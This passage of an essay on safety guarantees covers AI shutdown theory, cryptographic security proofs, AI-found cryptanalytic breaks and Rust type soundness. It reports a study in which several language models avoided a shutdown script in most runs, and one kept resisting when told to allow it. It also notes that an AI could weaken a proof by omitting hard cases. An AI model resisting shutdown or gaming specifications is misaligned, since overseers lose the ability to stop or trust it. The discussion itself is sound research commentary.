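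Nayebi would build the heads into every copy of the assistant, but an attacker might overwrite them. He therefore asks whether any method could check every modified agent. None can, because an agent, like the unrestricted drug pump, might misbehave only if some other program halts.

Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of steps and defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within those steps. His test runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data, and accepts the agent if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. An agent that commits a violation in one run in ten would usually pass, so the test does not establish safety as he defines it.

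### Do trained models have preferences?

These results assume that agents have utilities or consistent preferences. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, and training may not produce anything that works like one. Thornley replies that an agent only needs to act as if it had preferences. For example, the game-playing program MuZero acts as if it values rooks above knights, however it works internally. This makes the theorems relevant to trained models, but nobody can confirm that a model meets conditions such as transitivity in every situation. If a model fails one of these conditions, the theorems don't establish whether it will interfere with the button.

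Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument, but objects that the model leaves out the request to shut down. His dog likes to eat disgusting things, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running, but prefer to obey when asked to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, so even an agent that cares only about results may decide to stop.

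This works only if the agent cares about the right things. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about its goal but knows that it should maximize people's internal satisfaction. It might learn that drugs achieve this, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. That is plausible for many agents, but it is an assumption about what training produces. Thornley wanted a guarantee that does not depend on successful alignment.

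Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. A stable preference for staying on is a poor explanation for results that depend this much on wording.

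*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to run such tests on many kinds of tasks by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work. The agent can then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check the operator's digital signature. This mainly tests requirement 1, because an agent that stops when asked may still have a reason to prevent the request or to build a helper that ignores it.

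Companies can also state what they want in ordinary language. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft aims to ensure that humans keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence. That aim is easy to understand, but it doesn't by itself settle whether a model may argue against being switched off, or how much work it should sacrifice to ensure that its helpers can be stopped. Soares and colleagues ran into the second question when they tried to turn their requirements into a formula.

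## Proving that a design meets the criterion if an assumption holds

A list of requirements can rule out bad designs, but a design that meets every requirement may still be bad. Cryptographers can often go further and prove that a particular design meets the definition of security if some well-studied problem is hard, as Goldwasser and Micali did for their encryption scheme. They usually do this with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the design could also solve the problem with little extra work.

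### A reduction step by step

Full domain hash is a simple scheme for digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The signer publishes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. To sign a message, the signer uses a public hash function to turn it into a number *h* smaller than *n*. The signature is a number *x* such that *x*^*e* leaves the remainder *h* when divided by *n*. For example, if *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, the signature on a message that hashes to 8 is 2, because 2³ = 8. Finding *x* is easy for someone who knows the primes. Anyone else has to solve the RSA problem, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer when *n* is large enough.

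Suppose an attacker can forge a signature after seeing signatures on other messages of its choice. We could then use the attacker to solve the RSA problem for a random target *y*:

1. Run the attacker and supply every hash value it asks for.
2. For almost every message, pick a random *r* and give the remainder of *r*^*e* as the hash. If the attacker wants a signature on that message, answer *r*.
3. For one message, picked at random, give *y* as the hash.
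4. If the attacker forges a signature on that message, the forgery is a number whose *e*th power leaves the remainder *y*, which solves the problem.

All the hash values look equally random, so the attacker can't tell which message holds the target. If it asks for *q* hash values, its forgery will be on that message about once in *q* runs.

The proof gives people who believe the RSA problem is hard a reason to trust the signature scheme, but it doesn't show that the problem is hard. Many other schemes can depend on the same problem, so each attempt to solve it tests all of them.

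Cryptographers have to assume something either way, but Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* for proving a scheme secure from a simple assumption rather than assuming its security directly, because people can judge simple assumptions much better than complicated ones. For example, zero-knowledge proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldreich thinks an uninformed person would guess that no hard problem has such a proof. But the existence of these proofs follows from the assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is simple and resembles familiar experience.

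### How much security a proof can lose

Being right only once in *q* runs weakens the guarantee. A problem has 128-bit hardness if solving it takes about 2^128 steps. Attackers can compute hashes on their own machines, so suppose one asks for *q* = 2^60 of them. If this attacker can forge a signature in 2^*t* steps, we can use it to solve the RSA problem in about 2^(*t* + 60) steps. If the RSA problem has 128-bit hardness, *t* + 60 must be at least 128, so the proof guarantees only that *t* is at least 68.

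A machine performing a trillion steps per second would take about nine years to complete 2^68 steps, and a thousand such machines would take less than four days. To get a 128-bit guarantee from this proof, the signer would need keys large enough to give the RSA problem 188-bit hardness, which would make signing slower.

In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron published a better reduction for the same scheme. It plants disguised copies of the target in about one message in 2^30, instead of in a single message. If the attacker asks for 2^30 signatures, there is a 37% chance that it never requests one we can't supply, and its forgery then has a 1 in 2^30 chance of being on a planted message. The total loss is a factor of about 2^31.4, so the guarantee rises from 68 bits to almost 97.

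In that case the lower figure came from a weak argument, but sometimes the loss is real. Suppose 2^30 people encrypt the same known message with the same cipher, each with their own 128-bit key. An attacker who wants to find any one of the keys can try keys one by one, comparing each result with a sorted list of all the ciphertexts, and should find a match after about 2^98 tries. Any proof that starts from the 128-bit security of a single key must therefore lose at least 30 bits here.

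### Which assumptions a public challenge can refute

If many schemes depend on an assumption, people should be able to find out quickly if it is false. In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone can verify a refutation. The assumption that factoring is hard does well by this standard. Anyone can publish a large product of two primes, and whoever finds the primes can prove it by sending them in, without anyone else having to understand how they were found.

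Other assumptions are much harder to refute. Some proofs assume that if a program outputs a certain kind of pair of numbers, some other program can extract from it a secret number that links them. To refute this, a critic would have to present a program that outputs such pairs, not just a pair, and show that no program can extract the secret from it.

In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs used this distinction to prove a limit on succinct arguments, which are single messages that prove a puzzle has a solution and are much shorter than the solution. They call an assumption falsifiable if it can be written as a game between an attacker and an efficient challenger that can check at the end whether the attacker won. They showed that no reduction of the usual kind, which uses the attacker only as a black box, can base the full security of succinct arguments on a falsifiable assumption, unless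 that assumption is already false. Designers therefore rely on assumptions that are harder to refute, or analyze their designs as if a hash function were perfectly random.

### Pretending that a hash function is random

The proof for full domain hash already did this, because we supplied the attacker's hash values ourselves, whereas a real attacker would compute them with a published function such as SHA-256. In the random-oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway popularized in 1993, the hash function is an imaginary box that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Nobody can build the box, so a proof in this model is about a slightly different scheme from the one people use.

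In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure in the random-oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. In a simplified version, the signer first runs each message as a program, with the message itself as input. If the output equals the message's hash, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise the signer signs as usual. In the model, nobody can write a program that predicts the random oracle's output, so the key stays secret. With a real hash function, an attacker can get the key by submitting the function's own code as the message.

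No sensible designer would include such a trap, and for years all the known failures were similarly artificial. This changed in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, an attack on the Fiat-Shamir method, which is widely used to prove that a computation gave a certain result. In the interactive version of such a proof, a verifier asks random questions that a dishonest prover will probably fail to answer. With Fiat-Shamir, the prover instead hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the next question.

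The attack works on a standard proof system that people use in practice, based on a protocol called GKR. For any hash function, Khovratovich and colleagues can construct a computation that includes the hash function, so it can compute the question in advance and produce wrong values that pass that one check. They can also rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before but comes with an accepted proof of a false output. Someone who relies on such a proof therefore has to care how the program is written, even if they know what it does.

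### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that theorems and proofs are "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and that papers built around them frequently mislead readers. Goldreich, who read the preprint, called its claims "utterly wrong".

Goldreich disagrees with Koblitz and Menezes about what to do when a proof and common sense conflict. He says that they sometimes take a scheme that someone has proved secure, make a small change such as leaving out one bit, and expect it to stay secure. He replies that people understand why such a complicated scheme is secure only through the proof, and that the proof used that bit. He argues that intuition is especially unreliable in cryptography because attackers look for situations the designer did not imagine.

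Koblitz and Menezes were also reassured that researchers had found only contrived failures of the random-oracle model, whereas Goldreich warned that what is contrived in one setting may be natural in another. The 2025 attack supports his warning. He also wanted to abolish the model, and compared it to the bronze serpent that Moses made to cure snakebites and that King Hezekiah later destroyed because people had begun to worship it. Abolishing the model seems too harsh, because full domain hash has been in the literature for three decades and nobody has published a forgery that exploits the gap between the model and a good hash function.

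OAEP, a method of mixing a message with random bits before encrypting it with RSA, provides evidence for both sides. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof in the random-oracle model, and it became part of industry standards. According to *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004), Victor Shoup later noticed a gap in the accepted argument that OAEP resists an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. He also showed that the usual assumption, that the underlying function is hard to reverse, is presumably not enough to fill the gap.

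Fujisaki and colleagues repaired the result with a stronger assumption, that it is hard to recover even a certain part of the function's input. For RSA, this assumption is equivalent to the original one, so RSA-OAEP kept its guarantee, though with a much looser reduction. OAEP built on another function might not have kept it.

For about six years, people trusted a proof that did not establish what they thought it did. *Critical perspectives on provable security*, a later survey by Koblitz and Menezes, lists OAEP first in a table of major proofs that turned out to contain fallacies. The scheme survived, which suggests that its designers' judgment was better than their proof. But Shoup could find the gap only because Bellare and Rogaway had written out an argument for him to check. Goldreich thinks mistakes are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully. He blames many other failures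 on proofs that a scheme meets the wrong definition.

### Two hypotheses about running time

Even a correct proof is only as good as its assumption, and several prominent assumptions failed in 2026.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* places in a network, and this takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work produced only slight improvements, so researchers hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They used reductions to show that many other problems were at least as hard.

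*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying method after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on a related assumption. Claude instead developed an algorithm that refuted the assumption.

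The improvement has no immediate practical value. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*², and this comparison ignores the new algorithm's enormous constant overhead. But the hypotheses were about exponents, so a tiny reduction was enough to refute them. No public challenge could have refuted them, because the hypotheses, like asymptotic security, constrain only long-run behavior. The refutation required a proof, which Claude later certified in the proof assistant Lean.

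The reductions remain correct. A reduction from 3SUM to another problem turns a fast method for that problem into a fast method for 3SUM. Researchers had taken these reductions as evidence that the other problems were hard. Once Claude found a fast method for one of them, which involves triangles in sparse networks, the same reductions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

The paper first solves a problem called Exact Triangle in about *n*^2.9983 steps, a saving of 0.0017 in the exponent. The reduction from 3SUM preserves about half of this saving, which gives the 0.0008, and the one from APSP preserves about a third, which gives the 0.0005. The people who designed these reductions wanted to prove hardness, so they needed only to preserve some saving, however small. The amount preserved now matters too, because it determines how much faster the resulting algorithms are.

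What happened to the other results depends on the direction of the reduction:

| Type of result | Example | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Problems equivalent to 3SUM or APSP | Comparing two labeled trees | Faster algorithms |
| Problems known only to be at least as hard | Finding three points on a line among *n* points | No faster algorithm, but the old evidence of hardness is gone |
| Lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm | 3SUM by comparing sums of at most three inputs | Still true, since the new method falls outside the restriction |
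| Separate hypotheses | The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, about logical formulas | Unaffected |

Many people test a shared assumption, but when it fails, every result that used it as evidence loses that evidence at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams still call the outcome a great success for their field, whose main product was always the connections between problems. They suggest a replacement hypothesis about a more balanced version of the triangle problem, which their method does not speed up.

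### A signature scheme with a symmetry

HAWK was a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). HAWK disguises a simple grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and recovering the secret key means undoing the disguise.

HAWK's designers had a security proof, but van Gent and Pulles explain in *HAWK* (2025) that its assumption becomes trivially false at the scheme's actual key sizes, so it does not show that the proposed version is secure. The designers chose those sizes by looking at the best known attacks. The proof was still evidence that the overall design was sound, and it would be meaningful for much larger keys.

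The assumption, which was also new, is that an attacker who has seen many short vectors in the disguised grid can't produce another one except by making trivial changes to those. In 2024 other researchers found a symmetry of the grid that produced new short vectors with almost no work. HAWK's team responded by adding this symmetry to the list of trivial changes.

Van Gent and Pulles then proved that anyone who found one more symmetry could roughly halve the number of bits of security. They took this as evidence that further symmetries were hard to find, though they acknowledged that HAWK's problem might be easier than people thought. In May 2026, NIST said that a primary challenge was to better understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", in a statement quoted in the mailing list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

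Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found such a symmetry. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Straznickas and Weis give the details in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. They use van Gent and Pulles's method to get from the symmetry to the secret key, so, as with 3SUM, a reduction that researchers had offered as evidence of security became part of the attack.

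| Version | Estimated cost of finding the key before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a small test version) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

These exponents fell by 28% to 41%, somewhat less than the halving Anthropic describes. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. But restoring the original level of security would mean doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Its team withdrew it from the competition. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the attack showed a weakness in HAWK's specific design, not a failure of the mathematics behind it. The attack does not affect the other lattice schemes in NIST's process.

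HAWK also shows why it helps when a refutation is easy to check. According to The Hacker News (2026), the published program is expected to recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, so anyone with such a server can check it. The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, but that attack still requires far too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

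### Safety proofs that assume a model of the world

Some AI researchers want guarantees with the same structure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of high-stakes systems produce a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The accuracy of the world model is the assumption here, as the hardness of the RSA problem is for a signature scheme.

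Suppose a pump gives a patient a drug once an hour, and the specification is that the patient's blood must never contain more than 30 units. In the world model, the body removes at least 20% of the drug between doses. If the pump never gives more than 6 units at a time, we can prove that it meets the specification. The patient starts with none of the drug. If the level is at most 30 after one dose, it falls to at most 24 before the next, which raises it to at most 30.

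If the patient has damaged kidneys that remove only 10% an hour, the same pump could push the level toward 60 units, since at that level the body removes exactly 6 units an hour. The proof is still valid, but it assumed a patient whose kidneys work faster.

Andrew Dickson made this objection more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so its guarantees apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complex to model well. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous.

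Dalrymple and colleagues have partial answers. A world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as what happens is within the range it allows. The specification can require that harm be unlikely rather than impossible. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverge.

For the pump, the first answer means assuming only that the body removes at least 5% of the drug an hour. This covers the patient with damaged kidneys, but it lowers the largest provably safe dose from 6 units to 1.5. A typical patient, whose body removes 20% an hour, would then never have more than 7.5 units in their blood, which may be too little to help. A cautious model can therefore make a guarantee more believable but the system less useful. Doctors can probably find an acceptable compromise for a pump, but it is much less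 clear that anyone could for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has reliable limits on how people respond to what they read.

Even with better modeling, the model of a particular hospital or power grid would also get far less scrutiny than an assumption in cryptography. Thousands of researchers attack a few short assumptions about numbers because so many schemes depend on them. The model of a hospital or power grid would be long and would matter to few people outside it. HAWK's assumption was only a few lines long, and it still needed a correction within about two years.

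The largest test of Dalrymple's approach has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would produce systems with proofs for specific uses, such as managing an electricity grid. In late 2025 it moved away from funding specialized machine learning for this, because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly, and put more emphasis on tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

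### What remains hard when AI writes the proofs

An old objection to this approach, that formal proofs take experts far too long to write, is now much weaker. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker would probably have rejected the original argument for OAEP at the gap that Shoup found.

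A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone gave it, but not that this is the statement they needed. This is a small problem for 3SUM, because the statement fits in a sentence and every expert agrees what it means. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the statement would include the whole world model and the specification, and a person might have to read thousands of lines to know what had been proved. If an AI wrote those lines too, it could make the proof easier by leaving out difficult cases, and the checker would still accept the proof.

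AI can also help people find bad assumptions, as it did with HAWK and 3SUM. In both cases, however, the AI only had to attack mathematics. Checking whether a patient's kidneys remove 20% of a drug requires blood samples, which are cheap and can expose a wrong model while the dose is still low. Other errors in a world model might show up only in rare conditions that nobody can safely create, so an accident that the model was supposed to rule out could be the first evidence that the model is wrong.

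## Enforcing a stricter rule that a machine can check

Someone has to write a separate security proof for each design. Designers of programming languages want a guarantee that covers every program without a new proof each time. The property they want to guarantee is undecidable, so they enforce a stricter rule that a machine can check, and prove once that every program that follows the rule has the property.

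### Programs that do something undefined

The property is that a program never has undefined behavior. A program's behavior is undefined, meaning it may do anything, once it breaks an assumption made by the compiler, the software that translates it into instructions for a chip. For example, the program might read memory it has already given back, or two of its threads (parts that run at the same time) might change the same number without coordinating.

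*Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the programming language Rust. The programmer wrongly promises the compiler that an empty piece of memory holds a whole number *x*, then tests whether *x* is negative, zero or positive. The test fails, as if *x* were none of these. The failure disappears if the programmer moves the line that prints *x* above the test. Attackers exploit such mistakes. Around 70% of critical security vulnerabilities come from violations of memory safety, all of which are undefined behavior.

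### A harmless program that the checker rejects

A type checker reads a program's text before it runs and gives each expression a type, such as "integer" or "truth value". Addition needs two integers and produces an integer. An if-expression needs a truth value as its test and two branches of the same type. In a simple language, each rule depends only on the types of an expression's parts, so the checker can work from the smallest parts outward and always finishes.

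Suppose *n* is an integer and someone writes:

if *n* × *n* < 0 then 5 + true else 5

This program always returns 5, because no integer has a negative square. The other branch never runs, but it adds a number and a truth value, which the language does not define. The checker rejects the program because it checks both branches without working out which one will run.

A better checker could include rules about squares, but it would still reject some harmless programs. If the test in the program above were "program *p* halts within *n* steps", the program would be harmless for every *n* only if *p* never halted. A checker that accepted all the harmless programs and no others would therefore solve the halting problem. OpenDSA's *Type System*, a chapter of an online textbook, states that a type system that is safe and decidable is always incomplete.

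In this case the programmer can delete the useless branch. Other rejections are harder to work around. Rust, a programming language for software that needs close control of memory, allows a piece of data to have several users or to be changeable, but not both at once. This rule stops two threads from changing the same number. According to Rao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust*, the rule also makes it hard to write a doubly linked list, a common structure in which both neighbors of an item point to it and the item must stay changeable.

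### From Milner to progress and preservation

These restrictions are worthwhile only if the rule is sound, meaning that no program that passes does anything undefined. Milner proved this for a simple language in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978). He assigned faulty programs a special meaning, "wrong", and showed that no well-typed program (one that follows the typing rules) has that meaning.

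Milner's method needs a mathematical object to serve as the meaning of each program, and such objects proved hard to construct for languages with threads and changeable memory. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, describe the method that replaced it. Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen published it in 1994, and Robert Harper later simplified it. It treats a running program as an expression that changes in small steps. A program is stuck if it hasn't finished but no rule gives it a next step, as with 5 + true. The method consists of two theorems:

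1. Progress: a well-typed program has finished or can take another step.
2. Preservation: when a well-typed program takes a step, the result is also well-typed.

For example, "if 2 < 3 then 4 + 1 else 0" becomes "if true then 4 + 1 else 0", then "4 + 1", then "5". Each is a well-typed integer expression. A well-typed program stays well-typed by preservation, so by progress it never gets stuck. The proof about the drug pump's 30-unit limit used the same kind of argument.

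### Two gaps in the theorem

Proving progress and preservation became the standard way to show that a type system works. Timany and colleagues argue that the resulting theorem is too weak, because a language can satisfy it and still be terrible to program in.

Their example is a small library that hands out tickets. It keeps a private counter that starts at 0. One function returns the counter's current value as a new ticket and then adds 1 to the counter. Another checks that a ticket is less than the counter. Every ticket is below the counter once it is issued, and the counter only goes up, so the check should always succeed.

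The language can be extended with a command called gremlin, which either does nothing or picks any integer in memory and sets it to 0. Progress still holds, since gremlin can always take a step. Preservation also holds, since gremlin only replaces an integer with another integer, so the soundness theorem is still true. But a program can take ticket 0, which raises the counter to 1, and then run gremlin, which may reset the counter to 0. The check then fails because 0 is not less than 0, so programmers can no longer rely on private data.

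Gremlin is an absurd command, but Timany and colleagues point out that Java had something similar. Its reflection feature lets a program modify the private data of other objects, and before Java 9, programmers had no way to limit this.

The theorem also doesn't cover code that bypasses the checker. Most safe languages allow this, because programmers sometimes need a harmless operation that the rules forbid. In Rust, they put such code in a block marked "unsafe". Progress and preservation apply only to programs that the checker accepts in full. Rust's standard library uses unsafe code widely, and most Rust programs depend on it, so the theorem covers few of the programs that people run.

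These gaps are related. Programmers usually defend unsafe code by arguing that it relies only on private data that no other code can disturb. Gremlin would make every such argument false.

### Types as promises about behavior

Timany and colleagues recommend a different criterion, semantic typing. Under it, a piece of code has a type if its behavior meets the type's requirements, however the code is written. For instance, a function has the type "integer to integer" if, given any integer, it never gets stuck and anything it returns is an integer. By this definition, the if-expression about *n* × *n* has the type "integer", even though the checker rejects it.

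Semantic typing is undecidable, and proving that a particular piece of code has a semantic type can be arbitrarily hard. Researchers use semantic typing by proving two things about a language. First, a complete program with a semantic type never gets stuck, which follows almost directly from the definition. Second, each of the checker's rules holds when types are read as descriptions of behavior. For function calls, this means that if *f* behaves like a function from A to B and *x* behaves like an A, then *f*(*x*) behaves like a B.

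Any code the checker accepts therefore behaves as its type demands, and the older guarantee against getting stuck is a special case of this. The proof also covers programs that combine checked code with unsafe code. If a library contains unsafe code, its author can prove by hand that each function behaves as its type demands. No machine can decide whether this is true, but the author knows exactly what to prove. Any program the checker accepts can then use the library safely.

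Milner's theorem was already semantic in this sense. The approach fell out of favor in the 1990s because the mathematical objects it used as meanings were complicated and could not handle many features of realistic languages. Researchers later found a way to base semantic typing on how programs run, step by step, but the proofs were laborious and few people adopted it. The proof of the rule for function calls in Amal Ahmed's 2004 thesis had to track three states of the computer's memory, although the rule has nothing to do with changing memory. Researchers have since built Iris, a logical framework that handles most of this bookkeeping, and a proof assistant checks the results.

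### A safe-looking function that breaks Vec

Rust's Vec type, a list that can grow, shows why the behavior matters. Ralf Jung's essay *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016) describes a simplified Vec with three private fields: the address of a block of memory, the number of items the block can hold, and the number of items stored, called len. Vec's unsafe code relies on an invariant, a condition that must always hold. The address must point to a real block of the stated size, and the first len places in it must contain items.

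Now suppose someone adds a function to Vec that only increases len by 2. It contains no unsafe code, and the compiler accepts it because adding 2 to an integer is allowed. If a Vec has room for four items and stores three, calling the function sets len to 5. A program can then use the Vec to read a fourth item that nobody stored and a fifth that lies outside the block.

Jung also defines a new type with the same three fields and the same function. The function is harmless there because no code relies on len. The checker cannot distinguish the two versions, which differ only in what the fields are supposed to mean. Under semantic typing, the function has an acceptable type only in the harmless version.

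Checking that Vec is safe therefore means examining every function that can reach its private fields, not just the unsafe blocks. Jung notes that even academic researchers had got this wrong. The compiler stops code outside Vec's module from touching those fields, so nobody has to examine the rest of the program.

Library authors often don't document what their unsafe code requires. Rao and colleagues compared the documentation of unsafe functions in Rust's standard library with a list of standard safety conditions, such as "this address must not be zero". They found 181 functions with missing safety descriptions and 16 with defective ones.

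### What RustBelt proved and what it missed

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) applied semantic typing to Rust and gave the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic part of the language. It also proved that about ten standard libraries containing unsafe code, including locks and shared pointers but not Vec, behave as their types specify. The proof can be extended to a new library by proving that the library meets a precise condition.

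While working on the proof for Mutex, Rust's lock, Jung found a bug that many readers of the code had missed. He describes it in *How MutexGuard was Sync When It Should Not Have Been* (2017). A thread that locks a Mutex receives a guard, which gives access to the data inside. Rust labels a type "Send" if one thread may pass a value of that type to another, and "Sync" if several threads may use the same value at once. The compiler works out a new type's labels from those of its parts, and it labeled the guard Sync whenever the data inside was Send.

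That condition is too weak. A Cell is a container that its user can change without locking, so handing it to another thread is safe but sharing it is not. A program could put a Cell behind a lock, share the guard between two threads, and let both change the contents at once. Jung wrote such a program without unsafe code, and the compiler accepted it.

The semantic criterion exposed the error because Jung had to justify the guard's label. Threads that share a guard can all reach the data inside, so the data must be Sync, and no proof could succeed from the weaker assumption that it was Send. Checking the code line by line would not have revealed the mistake, which was a missing line that should have restricted the label. Version 1.19 of Rust fixed the bug, and Rust's tests now include a program of this kind that the compiler must reject. RustSec, a database of security advisories, lists the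 same mistake in another library's lock.

RustBelt's proof depended on simplifying assumptions, as cryptographic proofs do. One was that all threads see changes to memory in the same order. Real chips and compilers don't guarantee this, and Rust's libraries take advantage of that to run faster. *RustBelt Relaxed* (Dang, Jourdan and colleagues, 2019) redid the work without this assumption and uncovered another bug, this time in Arc, a pointer that several threads can share. One of Arc's functions did too little to synchronize threads (*The Tale of a Bug in Arc*, 2018). RustBelt had proved Arc safe, but that proof was valid only for the simplified memory.

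Researchers also use semantic typing to judge verification tools. Verus checks whether Rust code meets its programmer's specification. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large part of Verus's type system is sound, and studies how to extend it to handle mutable references in full. The obvious extension would let a proof use a variable's future value to set its present value. This leads to a contradiction, much like setting a number to one more than its own final value. Hance and colleagues avoid this by restricting where information about the future can go. Their proof does not cover Vec, which Verus still assumes to be correct.

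### Checking one run at a time

Few programmers have the time or skill to write semantic proofs. Miri, the tool that Jung, Kimock and colleagues built, is much easier to use. It runs a program once and checks that run for undefined behavior, rather than checking every possible run.

An ordinary run of a program can't show whether that run broke Rust's rules, because chips don't keep the necessary information. Suppose a program takes a pointer to a variable *y* and shifts it until it holds the address of another variable, *x*. Rust doesn't allow the program to use this pointer to change *x*, and the compiler may assume that this never happens. But on a chip, the pointer is just a number, identical to a legitimate pointer to *x*. Miri instead runs the program on an abstract machine, a formal model of how Rust programs work. The model records which block of memory each pointer came from, whether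 each byte has ever received a value, and which threads have synchronized with each other. Miri can therefore detect an illegal step when the program takes it.

Jung, Kimock and colleagues spent 11 days running Miri on the tests of the 100,778 Rust libraries with the most recent downloads. Of about 1.57 million tests, 70.3% passed, 22.5% failed for some reason, and 7.2% ran out of time. The table shows the results for the 59,136 libraries that had tests and could be compiled.

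| Result | Libraries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 30,651 | 51.8% |
| Undefined behavior | 4,595 | 7.8% |
| Needed an operation that Miri doesn't support | 12,853 | 21.7% |
| Examples in the documentation did not compile | 4,629 | 7.8% |
| Ran out of time | 3,478 | 5.9% |
| Other failures | 2,930 | 5.0% |

The 4,595 libraries don't necessarily contain 4,595 different bugs, since several may depend on the same faulty code. But Miri has found dozens of real bugs, some of them in Rust's standard library. In one case, a widely used random number library read memory at addresses that Rust forbids for that kind of access. Its developers knew about this, but believed it was fine on x86 chips because those chips allow it. Rust forbids it on every chip, and the compiler may rely on programs following that rule.

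Miri can miss bugs in programs with several threads, even when the tests cover the faulty code. The result of such a program can depend on which thread runs first, and Miri follows one randomly chosen order at a time. In a simple example where one thread writes a number while another reads it, Miri finds the mistake in about 90% of runs. It found a subtle bug in one of the standard library's locks in only about 5%. At that rate, a hundred independent runs would catch the bug more than 99% of the time. However, Rust also allows some outcomes that Miri can't produce, and more runs won't reveal bugs that depend on them.

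Miri's main weaknesses are that it is slow and that it can't run Rust programs that call libraries written in languages such as C. On a simple benchmark, it took 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as ordinary unoptimized code. Rust also has no complete official definition of undefined behavior, so Miri's developers work out with the compiler team what current compilers assume. If a later compiler assumes more, a program that passes today could become faulty without anyone changing it.

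### Keeping the uncheckable criterion as the standard

The type checker rejects some harmless programs, while Miri can pass harmful ones if the tests never trigger the problem. Neither tool decides whether a program is free of undefined behavior in every run, but both results count as errors by that criterion.

This made the guard's label a bug. The compiler followed its rules when it accepted Jung's program, so if those rules had defined safety, there would have been nothing to fix. The criterion also showed what the new rule should be. Jung asked what threads can do with a shared guard and required exactly what would make that safe.

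The method is practical because programmers can usually rewrite a program that the stricter rule rejects. When they can't, they can put the difficult part in a small unsafe block and give it extra attention.

### What trained AI systems would need

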